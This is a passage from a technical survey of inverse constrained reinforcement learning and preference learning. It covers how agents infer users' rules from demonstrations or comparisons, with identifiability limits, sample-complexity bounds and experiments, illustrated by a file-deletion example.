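| Action | Total reward compared with the expert's | Total cost that a feasible cost function must give it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes it | Not used | The same as the expert's |
| The expert avoids it | Higher | Higher than the expert's |
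| The expert avoids it | The same or lower | No higher than the expert's |

The result covers hard constraints, and soft ones if the expert never randomizes. If the constraint is soft and an action the expert avoided yields more reward, the expert must also have used up the whole budget, since otherwise the expert could have taken that action occasionally.

In the storage example, an expert who never errs and has a rule against deleting logs will always delete drafts. Deleting logs would earn more reward than deleting drafts, so every cost function in the feasible set penalizes it. Deleting fonts would earn less, so none of them penalizes that. But demonstrations can't reveal a prohibition the expert had no incentive to break, so a cost function that also banned deleting fonts would explain the expert's behavior just as well. The set excludes it only because Yue and colleagues require minimal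 costs. If the user does have a rule about fonts, the true cost function lies outside the set, and even unlimited data will lead the learner to a rule that is too permissive.

Yue and colleagues are inconsistent about the borderline case of paths with exactly the same reward as the expert's. In their informal explanation, they treat such a path as forbidden if it departs from the expert's, but their formal result doesn't penalize it. The formal result makes more sense, because an expert with two equally good routes may have just picked one.

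In experiments on four small gridworlds, the inferred constraint stopped improving before it fully matched the true one in two of them, whichever of six exploration strategies the learner used. Agents trained on the inferred constraints still approached the expert's reward and cost, because the expert had no reason to enter the forbidden cells the learner missed. If someone moved the goal so that the best route ran through those cells, the agent would have no reason to avoid them.

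A demonstrator who makes mistakes does provide a little evidence about rules that nobody is tempted to break, but a more skilled demonstrator provides less. With β = 1, a user who is allowed to delete fonts but not logs would delete fonts about 0.5% of the time. After about 610 demonstrations with no font deletions, a rule against deleting fonts starts to look likely, because the chance of seeing none without such a rule has fallen to 5%. With β = 2, reaching that point takes about 75,000 demonstrations.

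Demonstrations provide little evidence about a constraint that the demonstrator had no reason to break, which matters when the agent does have a reason. Few people tidying a folder have any reason to delete the backups, so their demonstrations provide almost no evidence about whether deleting them is allowed. But an agent that earns reward for every gigabyte it frees has an obvious reason to delete them.

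### When a known limit hides the reward

A constraint can also make the reward harder to infer. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the learner knows the constraint but not the reward, the reverse of the usual ICRL problem. Its simplest example has one state and two actions, with true rewards of 0 and 2, and the policy may choose the second action with probability at most 3/4.

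In terms of files, suppose a user can archive each file (reward 0) or delete it (reward 2), and company policy lets her delete at most three-quarters of them. The example assumes that she maximizes her expected reward plus the entropy of her choices, a measure of how random they are. Without a cap, this produces the same behavior as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1. If p is the share of files she deletes, she maximizes

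2p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is 2 − ln(p/(1 − p)), which reaches zero at p = 0.88, so without the policy she would delete 88% of the files. At p = 0.75 the slope is 2 − ln 3, or about 0.90. Since it is still positive, she deletes files right up to the cap.

An observer who knows about the cap sees her delete 75%. If deleting is worth g more than archiving, the slope at the cap is g − ln 3. She reaches the cap whenever g is at least ln 3 (about 1.10), so the observer can't tell whether g is 1.10, 2 or 200. The observer can rule out only smaller values, because with those she would have deleted less than 75%.

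Ordinary IRL ignores the cap and estimates g as exactly 1.10. The mistake shows only if the company drops its policy. Then an agent with the inferred reward would still delete 75% of the files, while the user would delete 88%. A learner that accounted for the cap but happened to settle on g = 10 would do even worse, deleting nearly every file.

The paper's general theorem describes all the rewards that make the expert's behavior optimal under known constraints. For an expert with this kind of noise, they have the form

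r = r₀ + potential shaping + Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Here r₀ is a reward that would explain the behavior if there were no constraints, and potential shaping shifts credit between steps. The last term is new, and it lets the learner add any non-negative multiple of the cost function cᵢ of each binding constraint, meaning one whose budget the expert has used up. In the example, r₀ has a gap of 1.10, and adding 0.90 times the cost of deleting gives the true reward. With other kinds of noise, or none, the expert may never take some action, and the learner can then also lower the reward for that action by any amount.

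When an expert's behavior satisfies a constraint with room to spare, the expert would have behaved the same way without it, so the demonstrations reveal nothing about that constraint.

The theorem also leads to a strict condition for transfer. If the learned reward has to give the right behavior for all slightly different transition probabilities and all thresholds, including no constraint at all, the demonstrations must determine the reward completely, except for an added constant. One way to achieve this is to consider only rewards built from a chosen set of features, where no nonzero combination of potential shaping and the constraints' costs can be built from those features. The paper gives a matrix rank test for this, which the designer can run if the dynamics and the constraints are known.

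In the two-action example, no choice of features passes the test. Shaping can raise or lower both rewards together, and the cost of deleting can change one of them separately, so combining them can produce any pair of rewards. In larger problems, some choices can pass. The paper compared two learners in a gridworld with 36 cells and two restricted areas. One allowed rewards only on the 20 border cells, which passes the test, and the other allowed rewards anywhere, which fails it. Both were given the expert's exact behavior. With the restrictions lifted, the border-only learner fell short of optimal performance by less than a trillionth and the other by 0.0017. When the learners ignored the constraints during training, the shortfalls were 0.29 and 0.59, respectively.

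Restricting the features helps only if the true reward can be built from those that remain. Restricting them to the border cells worked because the expert's reward could be built from those cells. The designer could not have learned from demonstrations alone to leave out the interior.

### Why a penalty may not replace a limit

Ordinary IRL reproduced the user's behavior under the cap by reducing the value of deleting from 2 to 1.10. This suggests that the designer could drop the cap and instead subtract a penalty of 0.90 for each deletion. The same paper proves that some penalty always works for a single task if the noise leaves only one optimal policy and some policy satisfies the constraints with some room to spare.

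Lindner and colleagues prove two propositions for cases outside those conditions. Both use one state and two actions, and each action may make up at most half of the choices, so the only safe policy is to choose each action half the time.

The first proposition concerns a noiseless expert who chooses each of two actions half the time. If IRL assigned one action a higher reward, this behavior would not be optimal, so the inferred rewards must be equal. But then always choosing the first action is also optimal, and that breaks the limit. Every safe policy here must randomize, but an MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that doesn't, so no IRL algorithm can avoid this problem.

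The second proposition uses two tasks with the same limits. In the first task both actions earn a reward of 1, and in the second they earn 0 and 1. A penalty makes the safe policy optimal only if subtracting it leaves both actions with equal value. The penalties must therefore be equal in the first task, but in the second the penalty must be 1 larger for the action with the higher reward. No single penalty works for both tasks, even if the learner knows the rewards in each.

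Noise solves the first problem but not the second. Suppose the user with the cap gets a new task in which deleting earns 3 instead of 2. The cap still holds her to 75%. With a fixed penalty of 0.90, the gap would be 2.10 and she would delete 89%. Keeping her at 75% would require a penalty of 1.90, because the right penalty depends on how much she gains by exceeding the limit.

This difficulty applies to limits that allow violations up to a budget. For a rule that allows no violations, one large penalty can work across many tasks, as long as obeying the rule is possible and the designer knows the most that breaking it could gain. Demonstrations from one task show only that the penalty outweighed the gains from breaking the rule in that task.

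Lindner and colleagues also tested the shortcut by comparing three versions of IRL with their own method, which stays within mixtures of demonstrated safe policies. On 10-by-10 grids that limited how often the agent could visit certain cells, none of the IRL versions learned safe policies, not even one that knew the demonstrators' true rewards. In a driving simulator, crashes also reduced the reward, and the IRL agents mostly avoided them, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when obeying these would have lowered their reward. Violations became much more frequent when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

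### When failure can no longer be avoided

A constraint inferred from perfect data may still differ from the one the expert had in mind. Suppose a driver's only rule is not to hit a tree. At 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow the car by 4 meters per second every second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 meters to stop. If there is no way around the tree, a driver heading toward it at that speed from 30 meters away will crash whatever they do next. A careful driver never gets into that position, so the demonstrations can't show whether the rule forbids only hitting trees or also being that close at that speed.

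Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that this holds in general. In control theory, a backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure states themselves. They show that an expert who must avoid only the failure states has the same optimal policies as one who must avoid the whole tube. An expert who never fails never enters the tube, since failure would then be unavoidable, and an expert who stays out of the tube also avoids the failure states inside it.

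Scobee and Sastry build a similar equivalence into their method. When a constraint leaves a state with no permitted action, they also forbid any action certain to lead there, and they repeat this until there are no more actions to forbid. The original and expanded lists of prohibitions then permit the same runs, so the demonstrations are equally likely under both.

Qadri and colleagues go on to show which of the two sets a common type of ICRL finds. The learner trains an agent without constraints, then fits a classifier that compares how often the agent and the expert visit each state s:

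score(s) = ln(agent's visits to s / expert's visits to s)

The score is infinite in any state that the agent visits but the expert never does. The theorem assumes that the learner solves each step exactly and that the expert has some probability of reaching every state from which failure is still avoidable. Under these assumptions, the states with infinite scores are exactly those from which failure is unavoidable.

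The assumption about the expert is strong, because this learner will forbid a safe state if the expert never had a reason to visit it. Demonstrations of many tasks help because together they cover more of the safe states. The classifier also has no bias toward small constraints. A learner with that bias might infer a smaller forbidden set, since the failure states alone explain the behavior equally well.

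Qadri and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other was about half as agile. For each car, the learned constraint roughly matched the unavoidable-failure states that a standard solver computed. This region nearly coincided with the obstacle for the agile car and was larger for the less agile one. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may explain why researchers assumed that ICRL recovers the failure states.

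The difference matters when a constraint learned on one system is applied to another. A rule learned from the car that needs 50 meters to stop would also keep a car with brakes twice as strong 50 meters from the tree at that speed, although that car could stop in 25. In some tasks, such a rule might leave no permitted route. Transfer from a very agile system is safer, because the learned constraint is close to the true failure states and an agent that knows its own dynamics can work out how much distance it needs.

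Software has similar points of no return. If a computer offers no way to cancel a scheduled deletion, a careful user will never schedule one for a file she needs. A learner may conclude that scheduling such a deletion is forbidden, and apply that rule on a computer where the user could easily cancel the deletion.

Anwar and colleagues did transfer constraints between robots successfully, but for the transfer to the simple robot, they trained the network only on the robot's position, so it could not learn a rule that depended on speed. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. For future work, they propose collecting demonstrations from several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. This would exclude states from which the agile car can avoid the tree but the slow one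 can't, so the result would be closer to the true failure states.

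## How many demonstrations a constraint takes

Most of the results so far assume that the learner knows the expert's exact policy, but a real learner has only a finite number of recordings. Published bounds on how many it needs range from a few hundred to many billions, largely because they differ in what they count and what they guarantee.

| Source | What it counts | What the learner knows beforehand | What it obtains |
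|---|---|---|---|
| *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Recorded runs by one expert | The constraint, and the features that make up the reward | A policy nearly as good as the expert's in the same setting |
| Yue and colleagues | Steps in the environment, with the expert's choice observed at each | The reward | An estimate of the minimal costs that explain the expert's behavior |
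| Lindner and colleagues | Demonstrators with different goals | The features that make up the costs, and that every demonstrator is safe | A set of safe policies, which usually includes the best one for a new task |

### Matching an expert under a known constraint

The first row is the easiest case. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as "a file was deleted" or "the user was interrupted", and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The learner averages each feature over the recorded runs and looks for a permitted policy with similar averages. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this many runs are enough:

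N = (32R²/ε²) · ln(2d/δ)

R is the largest value any feature can take, and δ is again the failure probability. The error ε is how far the learner falls short of the expert in average reward per step, with later steps discounted. If the expert's objective includes a bonus for randomness, this reward includes it. With R = 1, d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 19,200 runs. If each run is a five-minute session of tidying a folder, the recordings total about 1,600 hours.

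The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its true value. For one feature, the chance of an error above ε/4 is at most 2e^(−Nε²/(32R²)). For d features, the chance that at least one error is that large is at most d times this bound, and setting the result equal to δ gives N. These errors can count twice, once when the learner fits its policy to the averages and once when we compare that policy with the real expert. The rest of ε allows for recordings that stop before the task does. Each recording needs 42 steps with γ = 0.9 and about 440 with γ = 0.99.

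Halving ε quadruples N, to about 76,700, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The bound for direct labels grew only in proportion to 1/ε, because one contradictory label was enough to reject a rule, whereas one recording can't show that an average is wrong. Doubling the number of features adds only about 2,200 runs, and the number of states matters only if each state has its own feature.

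A policy can be nearly as good as the expert's and still behave quite differently. The user deletes 75% of her files because company policy caps her there. If her objective gives entropy a weight of 1, the paper's bound on the difference between the two policies is √(2ε), or about 0.45 for ε = 0.1. The bound covers the summed differences in probability over both actions, so the probability of deleting can differ by half that, and an agent trained on 19,200 runs might delete only 53% of the files. It would stay within the 75% cap only because it was given the cap from the start.

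### Exploring to find an unknown constraint

In the setting Yue and colleagues study, the learner knows the reward but not the constraint or the dynamics. It explores the environment and observes what the expert would do in every state it visits. This is a lot to ask of an expert, because the learner also visits states the expert would normally avoid. The user with the untidy folder would have to answer a question at every step of the agent's exploration.

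Their algorithm BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction) repeats four steps:

1. Estimate from the data so far where each action leads and what the expert does in each state. Then calculate how wrong the estimated cost of each action could still be.
2. Find a policy that would do best if these possible errors were rewards, so that the agent heads for the parts of the environment it knows least about.
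3. Follow this policy for several episodes, recording each outcome and the expert's choice.
4. Stop if the largest possible error, divided by 1 − γ, is at most ε. Otherwise start again.

When BEAR stops, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cost function in the true feasible set has a close match in the estimated set, and vice versa. Here ε is the error in expected total cost. The number of steps is at most of the order of

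σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²), with σ = γC[R(3 + γ)/g + (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)²

leaving out constants and logarithms. (When σ is very small, √2·C takes its place.) S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and C and R are the largest possible cost and reward for one step. The last quantity, g, is the smallest nonzero reward advantage: the smallest amount by which one departure from the expert's policy changes the total reward.

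A small g makes the problem hard because the learner recognizes a prohibited action by the extra reward it would have earned. If deleting the logs would free barely more space than deleting the drafts, a small error in the estimates could hide the rule against deleting logs, or suggest a rule that doesn't exist. Halving g multiplies the bound by about four. The bound grows even faster with the horizon, as the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ). Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by about a million if g and ε stay the same.

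The bound is too large to use for planning how much data to collect, even for small problems. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, and g = 0.1, the expression comes to about 500 billion steps if we accept an error of 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total cost. The bound is useful for showing what makes a constraint take more steps to learn.

BEAR also explores parts of the environment that no good policy would enter. A second algorithm, PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration), explores only with policies that could still be optimal. Their estimated reward must be close to the best found so far, and their estimated cost must not exceed the lowest estimate by much more than the budget. Both allowances shrink as the estimates improve.

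The bound for PCSE is the smaller of BEAR's bound and a second expression, which falls as the budget tightens and as the smallest cost advantage between actions grows. So a rule is easier to infer when breaking it has a much higher cost than obeying it. An optimal action has no advantage over itself, so the minimum over all actions would be zero, and the second expression helps only if the minimum excludes optimal actions. Yue and colleagues compared six exploration strategies on the four gridworlds described earlier, and PCSE needed the fewest samples.

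These bounds give a number of steps that is enough, but fewer might also be enough. Yue and colleagues left it to future work to find lower bounds, which would show how many steps any algorithm needs. They cite a lower bound by Metelli and colleagues (2023) for the related problem of estimating the feasible set of rewards.

### Mixing safe demonstrators

Lindner and colleagues assume much less about the demonstrators. Their method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), uses demonstrations by people who have different, unknown goals but obey the same constraints. The demonstrators can be bad at their tasks as long as they are safe.

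CoCoRL relies on the fact that mixtures of safe policies are safe. If the agent follows demonstrator i's policy with probability λᵢ, and that policy has expected cost Jᵢ, then the mixture's expected cost is Σᵢ λᵢJᵢ, which can't exceed the threshold if no Jᵢ does. This holds for each constraint separately, so CoCoRL doesn't need the number of constraints as an input.

CoCoRL forbids every policy outside these mixtures. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe. For any policy outside the mixtures, some combination of limits and goals would explain all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe. With too few demonstrators, CoCoRL therefore forbids some safe policies. The minimal costs in the previous approach are too permissive instead, since they allow whatever the expert had no incentive to do.

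How many demonstrators CoCoRL needs depends on the shape of the true safe set. If we describe each policy by its expected total of each feature, the safe policies form a polyhedron, and for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features some corner is always optimal. Suppose the demonstrators are perfect, and the agent's new task comes from the same distribution as their goals. If the safe set has at most V corners, the agent has a chance of at least 1 − δ of losing nothing on the new task once the number of demonstrators reaches

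k ≥ ln(δ/V) / ln(1 − δ/V)

At δ = 0.1, this gives about 460 demonstrators for 10 corners and about 6,900 for 100.

To see why, let p be the chance that a random task has its best policy at a particular corner. That corner causes a loss only if the new task needs it and no demonstrator has shown it. The probability of this is p(1 − p)ᵏ. If p is at most δ/V, the product is also at most δ/V. If p is larger, k is large enough to make (1 − p)ᵏ at most δ/V. Adding up the V corners gives a probability of loss of at most δ.

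The same argument can give much smaller numbers. p(1 − p)ᵏ is at most 1/(2.718k) for any p, so V/(2.718δ) demonstrators are enough. That is 37 demonstrators for 10 corners and 368 for 100.

The number of corners can grow like n to the power d/2, where n is the number of constraints and d is the number of features. With ten features, doubling the number of constraints could multiply both the number of corners and the number of demonstrators needed by about 32.

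Imperfect demonstrators make the guarantee far weaker. If they are Boltzmann-rational in their choice of whole policies, the bound becomes

k ≥ ln(δ/V) / ln(1 − e^(−βd/(1 − γ)))

With only three features, 10 corners, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10¹³ demonstrations. It also rises with the demonstrator's skill, β, even though perfect demonstrators need only 460. This happens because the proof relies on the smallest probability that an imperfect demonstrator could give to any policy, which shrinks as skill grows. So the bound probably reflects the method of proof more than the number of demonstrations needed from imperfect demonstrators.

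A "demonstrator" in these counts is also a whole policy, known exactly, and in practice the learner has to estimate each one from recordings. Lindner and colleagues prove that it needs more than

d · ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

recordings of each demonstrator to keep the expected cost within ε of every threshold, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10 features, three constraints, 200 demonstrators, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, that is about 470 recordings each, or 94,000 altogether. An alternative is to allow for the uncertainty in each estimate and keep only the mixtures that are safe either way. This removes the overshoot but takes more computation and can make the agent very cautious.

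### CoCoRL in grids and at an intersection

CoCoRL stayed safe on the 10-by-10 grids where the IRL methods were unsafe, and it approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrators grew. Each grid had 20 possible goals and 10 limited cells. Lindner and colleagues also compared CoCoRL with an idealized imitator that stores every demonstrated policy and uses whichever is best for the new task. The two did equally well on the original grids and when the goals moved. The demonstrators' moves had sometimes failed at random, and when Lindner and colleagues removed this randomness, the imitator broke the limits but CoCoRL did not.

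Whether a policy satisfies the constraints depends only on its feature totals, such as how often it enters each limited cell. In the new environment, CoCoRL plans a new policy whose totals stay within mixtures of the demonstrated totals, so it satisfies the constraints even when the dynamics change. The imitator repeats the old policies, which may now produce different totals. The risk for CoCoRL is that no policy in the new environment can reach the permitted totals.

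In the driving simulator, the agent had to cross a four-way intersection. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with different routes and preferences, all subject to the same constraints. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards and remained safe. In one test, it had seen only left and right turns and had to drive straight. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then faced aggressive ones.

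With few demonstrations, the optimizer sometimes failed to find any policy in the safe set. The car then used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned nothing. The safety results for small samples therefore include cases where the car never crossed.

### Knowing when there are too few

The bounds so far require quantities a designer rarely knows, such as the number of corners or the smallest reward advantage. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the designer check a dataset after collecting it. The designer chooses a confidence level, say 90%, and a reward the agent should reach. The method looks for a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one, and trains an agent under it. If the agent's reward falls short of the target, the method flags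 the dataset as having too few demonstrations.

This works because the learner becomes stricter when it has less evidence. A neural network compares each run with the demonstrations and produces a probability distribution over the share of people who would call the run safe. Earlier methods used the mean of such a distribution. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use a low quantile instead. For 90% confidence, this is the value that the true share has a 90% chance of exceeding.

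If a run resembles four safe demonstrations and there is no evidence against it, the distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 1, which has a mean of 0.83 and a 10% quantile of 0.63. With 40 such demonstrations, the mean is 0.98 and the 10% quantile is 0.95. An agent that acts only when this quantile is at least 0.9 would need 21 demonstrations.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues trained agents on 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations in a simulated walking task, with the confidence level set at 80%. Violations eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and agents with more demonstrations earned more reward. Raising the reward target from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the minimum number of demonstrations needed. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward.

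The confidence level is only as accurate as the network's estimates. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks but not in the fifth, which was hard for every method. The confidence level is also the probability that the constraint is strict enough, which is different from a violation rate. At 70% confidence, there is a 30% chance that the constraint is too loose, and an agent trained under a loose constraint might violate the true one in nearly every run.

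The reward can also be low because the true constraint makes the target impossible. In that case, the method will keep requesting demonstrations that can't help.

### Assumptions that reduce the number

Several papers from 2026 get more out of each demonstration, and each does so by assuming something more about the demonstrators or the task.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* improves on the square-root rate for learning a reward. The result assumes that the expert's objective includes entropy, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the weights can be identified from the expert's behavior. Once there are enough runs, the KL divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs, so halving it takes twice as many runs instead of four times as many.

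The file-deletion example shows where the improvement comes from. Without the cap, the user deletes 88% because that maximizes her objective, so the objective is flat at that point. An agent that misses by one percentage point loses about 0.0005, and one that misses by two loses about 0.0019, roughly four times as much, because the loss grows with the square of the miss. The miss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so the loss is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

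With the cap, she stops at 75%, although deleting more would still raise her objective. An agent that deletes 74% loses about 0.009, and one that deletes 73% loses about twice that, so in this example a binding constraint makes the rate slow again. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers tasks without such constraints, so its rate may not apply to learning under a limit.

The paper also proves a matching lower bound. When actions have deterministic outcomes and the assumptions about the expert hold, no method can make the squared error in the weights shrink faster than d/n, for d features. A difference between two rewards adds to this error only as far as it affects behavior. When outcomes are random, it is not known whether any practical algorithm is as efficient as possible. The lower bound applies to rewards, so it doesn't settle how many demonstrations a constraint needs.

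Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators without assuming a noise model. Their method requires a declared upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward. The learner keeps only the reward functions consistent with every demonstrator's bound, so each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues show that demonstrators who make different mistakes can narrow the set to reward functions under which the best policy is optimal, or nearly so, even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal. They prove that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough, but that result doesn't give the number.

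The declared bounds have to be right. Suppose asking before a deletion is worth 1 and not asking is worth 0. A user who asks 80% of the time falls short of the best policy by 0.2. Suppose also that the learner is limited to non-negative rewards that add up to 1. If someone declares a bound of 0.2 on her shortfall, the possible values of asking range from 0.375 to 1, which includes the true value. If they overrate her and declare 0.1, the range becomes 0.44 to 0.75, which excludes the true value, and more recordings of the same user would not reveal the mistake.

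In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train an agent to act safely without trying to recover the constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, observes the reward and treats similarity to demonstrated states as evidence of safety. It penalizes unfamiliar states and discourages the agent from valuing an action in such a state above a similar demonstrated step. They gave every method 40 human demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks. No demonstration violated a constraint.

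| Task | Cost when the agent ignores constraints | Cost with SafeQIL | Reward with SafeQIL | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among obstacles | 49 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circling within boundaries | 392 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task, but it matched the human reward only in the circling task. An older method that infers constraints did better there, with a cost of 5 and nearly the same reward. No method came close to the humans' zero cost on all four tasks. The results are also noisy. Papadopoulos and Vouros used three random seeds, and the cost in the button task had a standard deviation of 73. Forty demonstrations cover only a small part of what a person could safely do, so a learner that relies on resemblance to them will avoid many safe states.

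A single good demonstration can reveal much more if the learner assumes that no small change would have improved it. Suppose a driver holds a steady 50 on an empty road although going slightly faster would earn more reward. Then something must forbid 51, and the learner has located the limit from one run. Optimization theory expresses this through the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. If we ignore the dynamics, they require

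∇r = λ∇c, with λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0

at each demonstrated step, where r is the reward and c is a constraint function that must not exceed zero. If the reward could still rise in some direction, so that ∇r isn't zero, λ must be positive. Then c must equal zero, which means the driver is exactly at the limit.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use these conditions to train a neural network that represents the constraint. The conditions locate the limit, but the network also needs examples of what lies beyond it, which many other methods get by letting an agent break the rules during training. Zhang and colleagues learn a model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations and use it to generate nearby runs that would have earned more reward. They treat these runs as examples of forbidden behavior,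 without anyone having to carry them out. In simulated robot tasks, the method recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets, and it used less data, all of it safe.

The method needs a known reward, a dynamics model that is accurate near the demonstrations, and demonstrators who take every small improvement the rules allow. If the driver stayed at 50 out of habit, the method would infer a speed limit that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues generate their examples close to the demonstrations, where the learned model is most reliable, so the method makes it no easier to find prohibitions far from anything the expert did.

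## How many comparisons a preference takes

A careful user tidying a folder never deletes the backups, so her demonstrations give almost no evidence about deleting them. A comparison can test this directly by showing her one run that deletes the backups and one that leaves them alone. But each answer is only a choice between two runs, and she sometimes chooses the worse one, so the learner needs many answers.

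In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove how fast the error shrinks under the Bradley-Terry model. They set β to 1 and assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The reward gap between two options is then θ·x, where θ is the list of weights and x is the difference between the options' features.

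The learner chooses the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The same weights have to fit all the pairs, so what the learner gets from answers about one pair also applies to others with the same features.

For n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated weights θ̂ satisfy

√( (1/n) Σᵢ ((θ̂ − θ)·xᵢ)² ) ≤ C · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (κ²n) )

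The left side is the typical error in the reward gap, averaged over the pairs the person compared. C is an unspecified constant, and κ depends on how lopsided the comparisons can be. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed, but it hardly changed the number of recordings needed to match an expert. This is because a recording measures every feature at once, while a comparison gives one answer about their weighted sum.

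The average covers only the compared pairs. If the two runs in every pair treat the backups alike, the bound holds no matter how wrong the weight on deleting backups is. But the learner doesn't need to see every pair. In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) show that it can learn to rank two options exactly when their feature difference is a combination of differences that people compared. For example, comparing drafts with caches and caches with logs is enough to rank drafts against logs. When this condition fails, two different rewards produce identical data, and they prove that no algorithm can do well under both, even with unlimited comparisons.

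People can also rank several options at once. A ranking of four options contains six pairs, and Zhu and colleagues show that treating the pairs as separate comparisons works. Fitting the ranking as a whole uses the data more efficiently when the sample is very large.

### Lopsided comparisons

The constant κ is the smallest slope of the choice probability. If g is the largest possible reward gap, then

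κ = 1 / (2 + eᵍ + e⁻ᵍ)

Raising a gap from 2 to 3 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 88% to 95%, which is easy to notice. Raising it from 6 to 7 changes the chance from 99.75% to 99.91%. (For g, Zhu and colleagues use the largest reward of a single option in their result for pairs and twice that in one for rankings. Two options can differ by twice the largest reward, so the second is safer.)

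The table shows how this affects the number of labels needed. The third column gives the number for estimating one pair's gap with a standard error of 0.1. The last column applies the bound to ten features, with an error of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1.

| Reward gap | κ | Comparisons for one pair | Comparisons in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 400 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 950 | 118,000 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 5,700 | 4.2 million |
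| 6 | 0.0025 | 40,500 | 214 million |

At ten seconds each, 118,000 comparisons take about 330 hours, and 214 million take about 300 years of full-time work. The bound grows 1,800-fold between gaps of 2 and 6, but the number of comparisons needed for one pair grows only 43-fold. The bound grows faster because its proof combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible slope, although the slope is smallest for lopsided comparisons, whose answers have the least noise. For large samples, the 43-fold increase is the better guide.

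With a gap of 6, the person chooses the worse option about once in 400 comparisons. After 400 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that she has never chosen it. In that case, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite unless the designer caps it.

A single answer is still right 99.75% of the time, which is enough for an agent that only has to choose between those two options.

### Choosing cautiously where comparisons are few

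Suppose users compare clearing a cache with deleting drafts 10,000 times, but compare clearing a cache with deleting backups only once. The true reward for deleting backups is 1 lower than for clearing a cache, so there is a 27% chance that the user mistakenly prefers deleting backups in that one comparison. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives deleting backups the highest reward the designer allows, and an agent that acts on the estimate deletes the backups. The agent's expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, and another million comparisons between clearing a cache and deleting drafts wouldn't reduce it.

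Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist at any sample size n. They construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that maximizes the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. In the same problem, a pessimistic agent's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The pessimistic agent considers every list of weights that is reasonably consistent with the answers. It scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of these lists gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. This amounts to subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward. With only one answer about the backups, the penalty for deleting them is large, so the agent does not delete them.

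With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic method's loss is at most the earlier bound multiplied by Λ, which is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy poorly. Zhu and colleagues also prove that for any method, there is a problem on which the loss is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n), provided that d is above 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is large enough. Pessimism is therefore close to the best possible in its dependence on coverage, features and sample size. This lower bound doesn't contain κ, so it doesn't show how much lopsided comparisons must increase the loss.

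Uncertainty is hard to calculate for a large neural network. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis helps justify this. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which changes how the reward is fitted. Among rewards that fit the answers about equally well, the learner favors one under which even the best policy gains little over a reference policy. If the learner can collect new comparisons as it goes, it instead favors optimistic rewards, because new answers will correct them.

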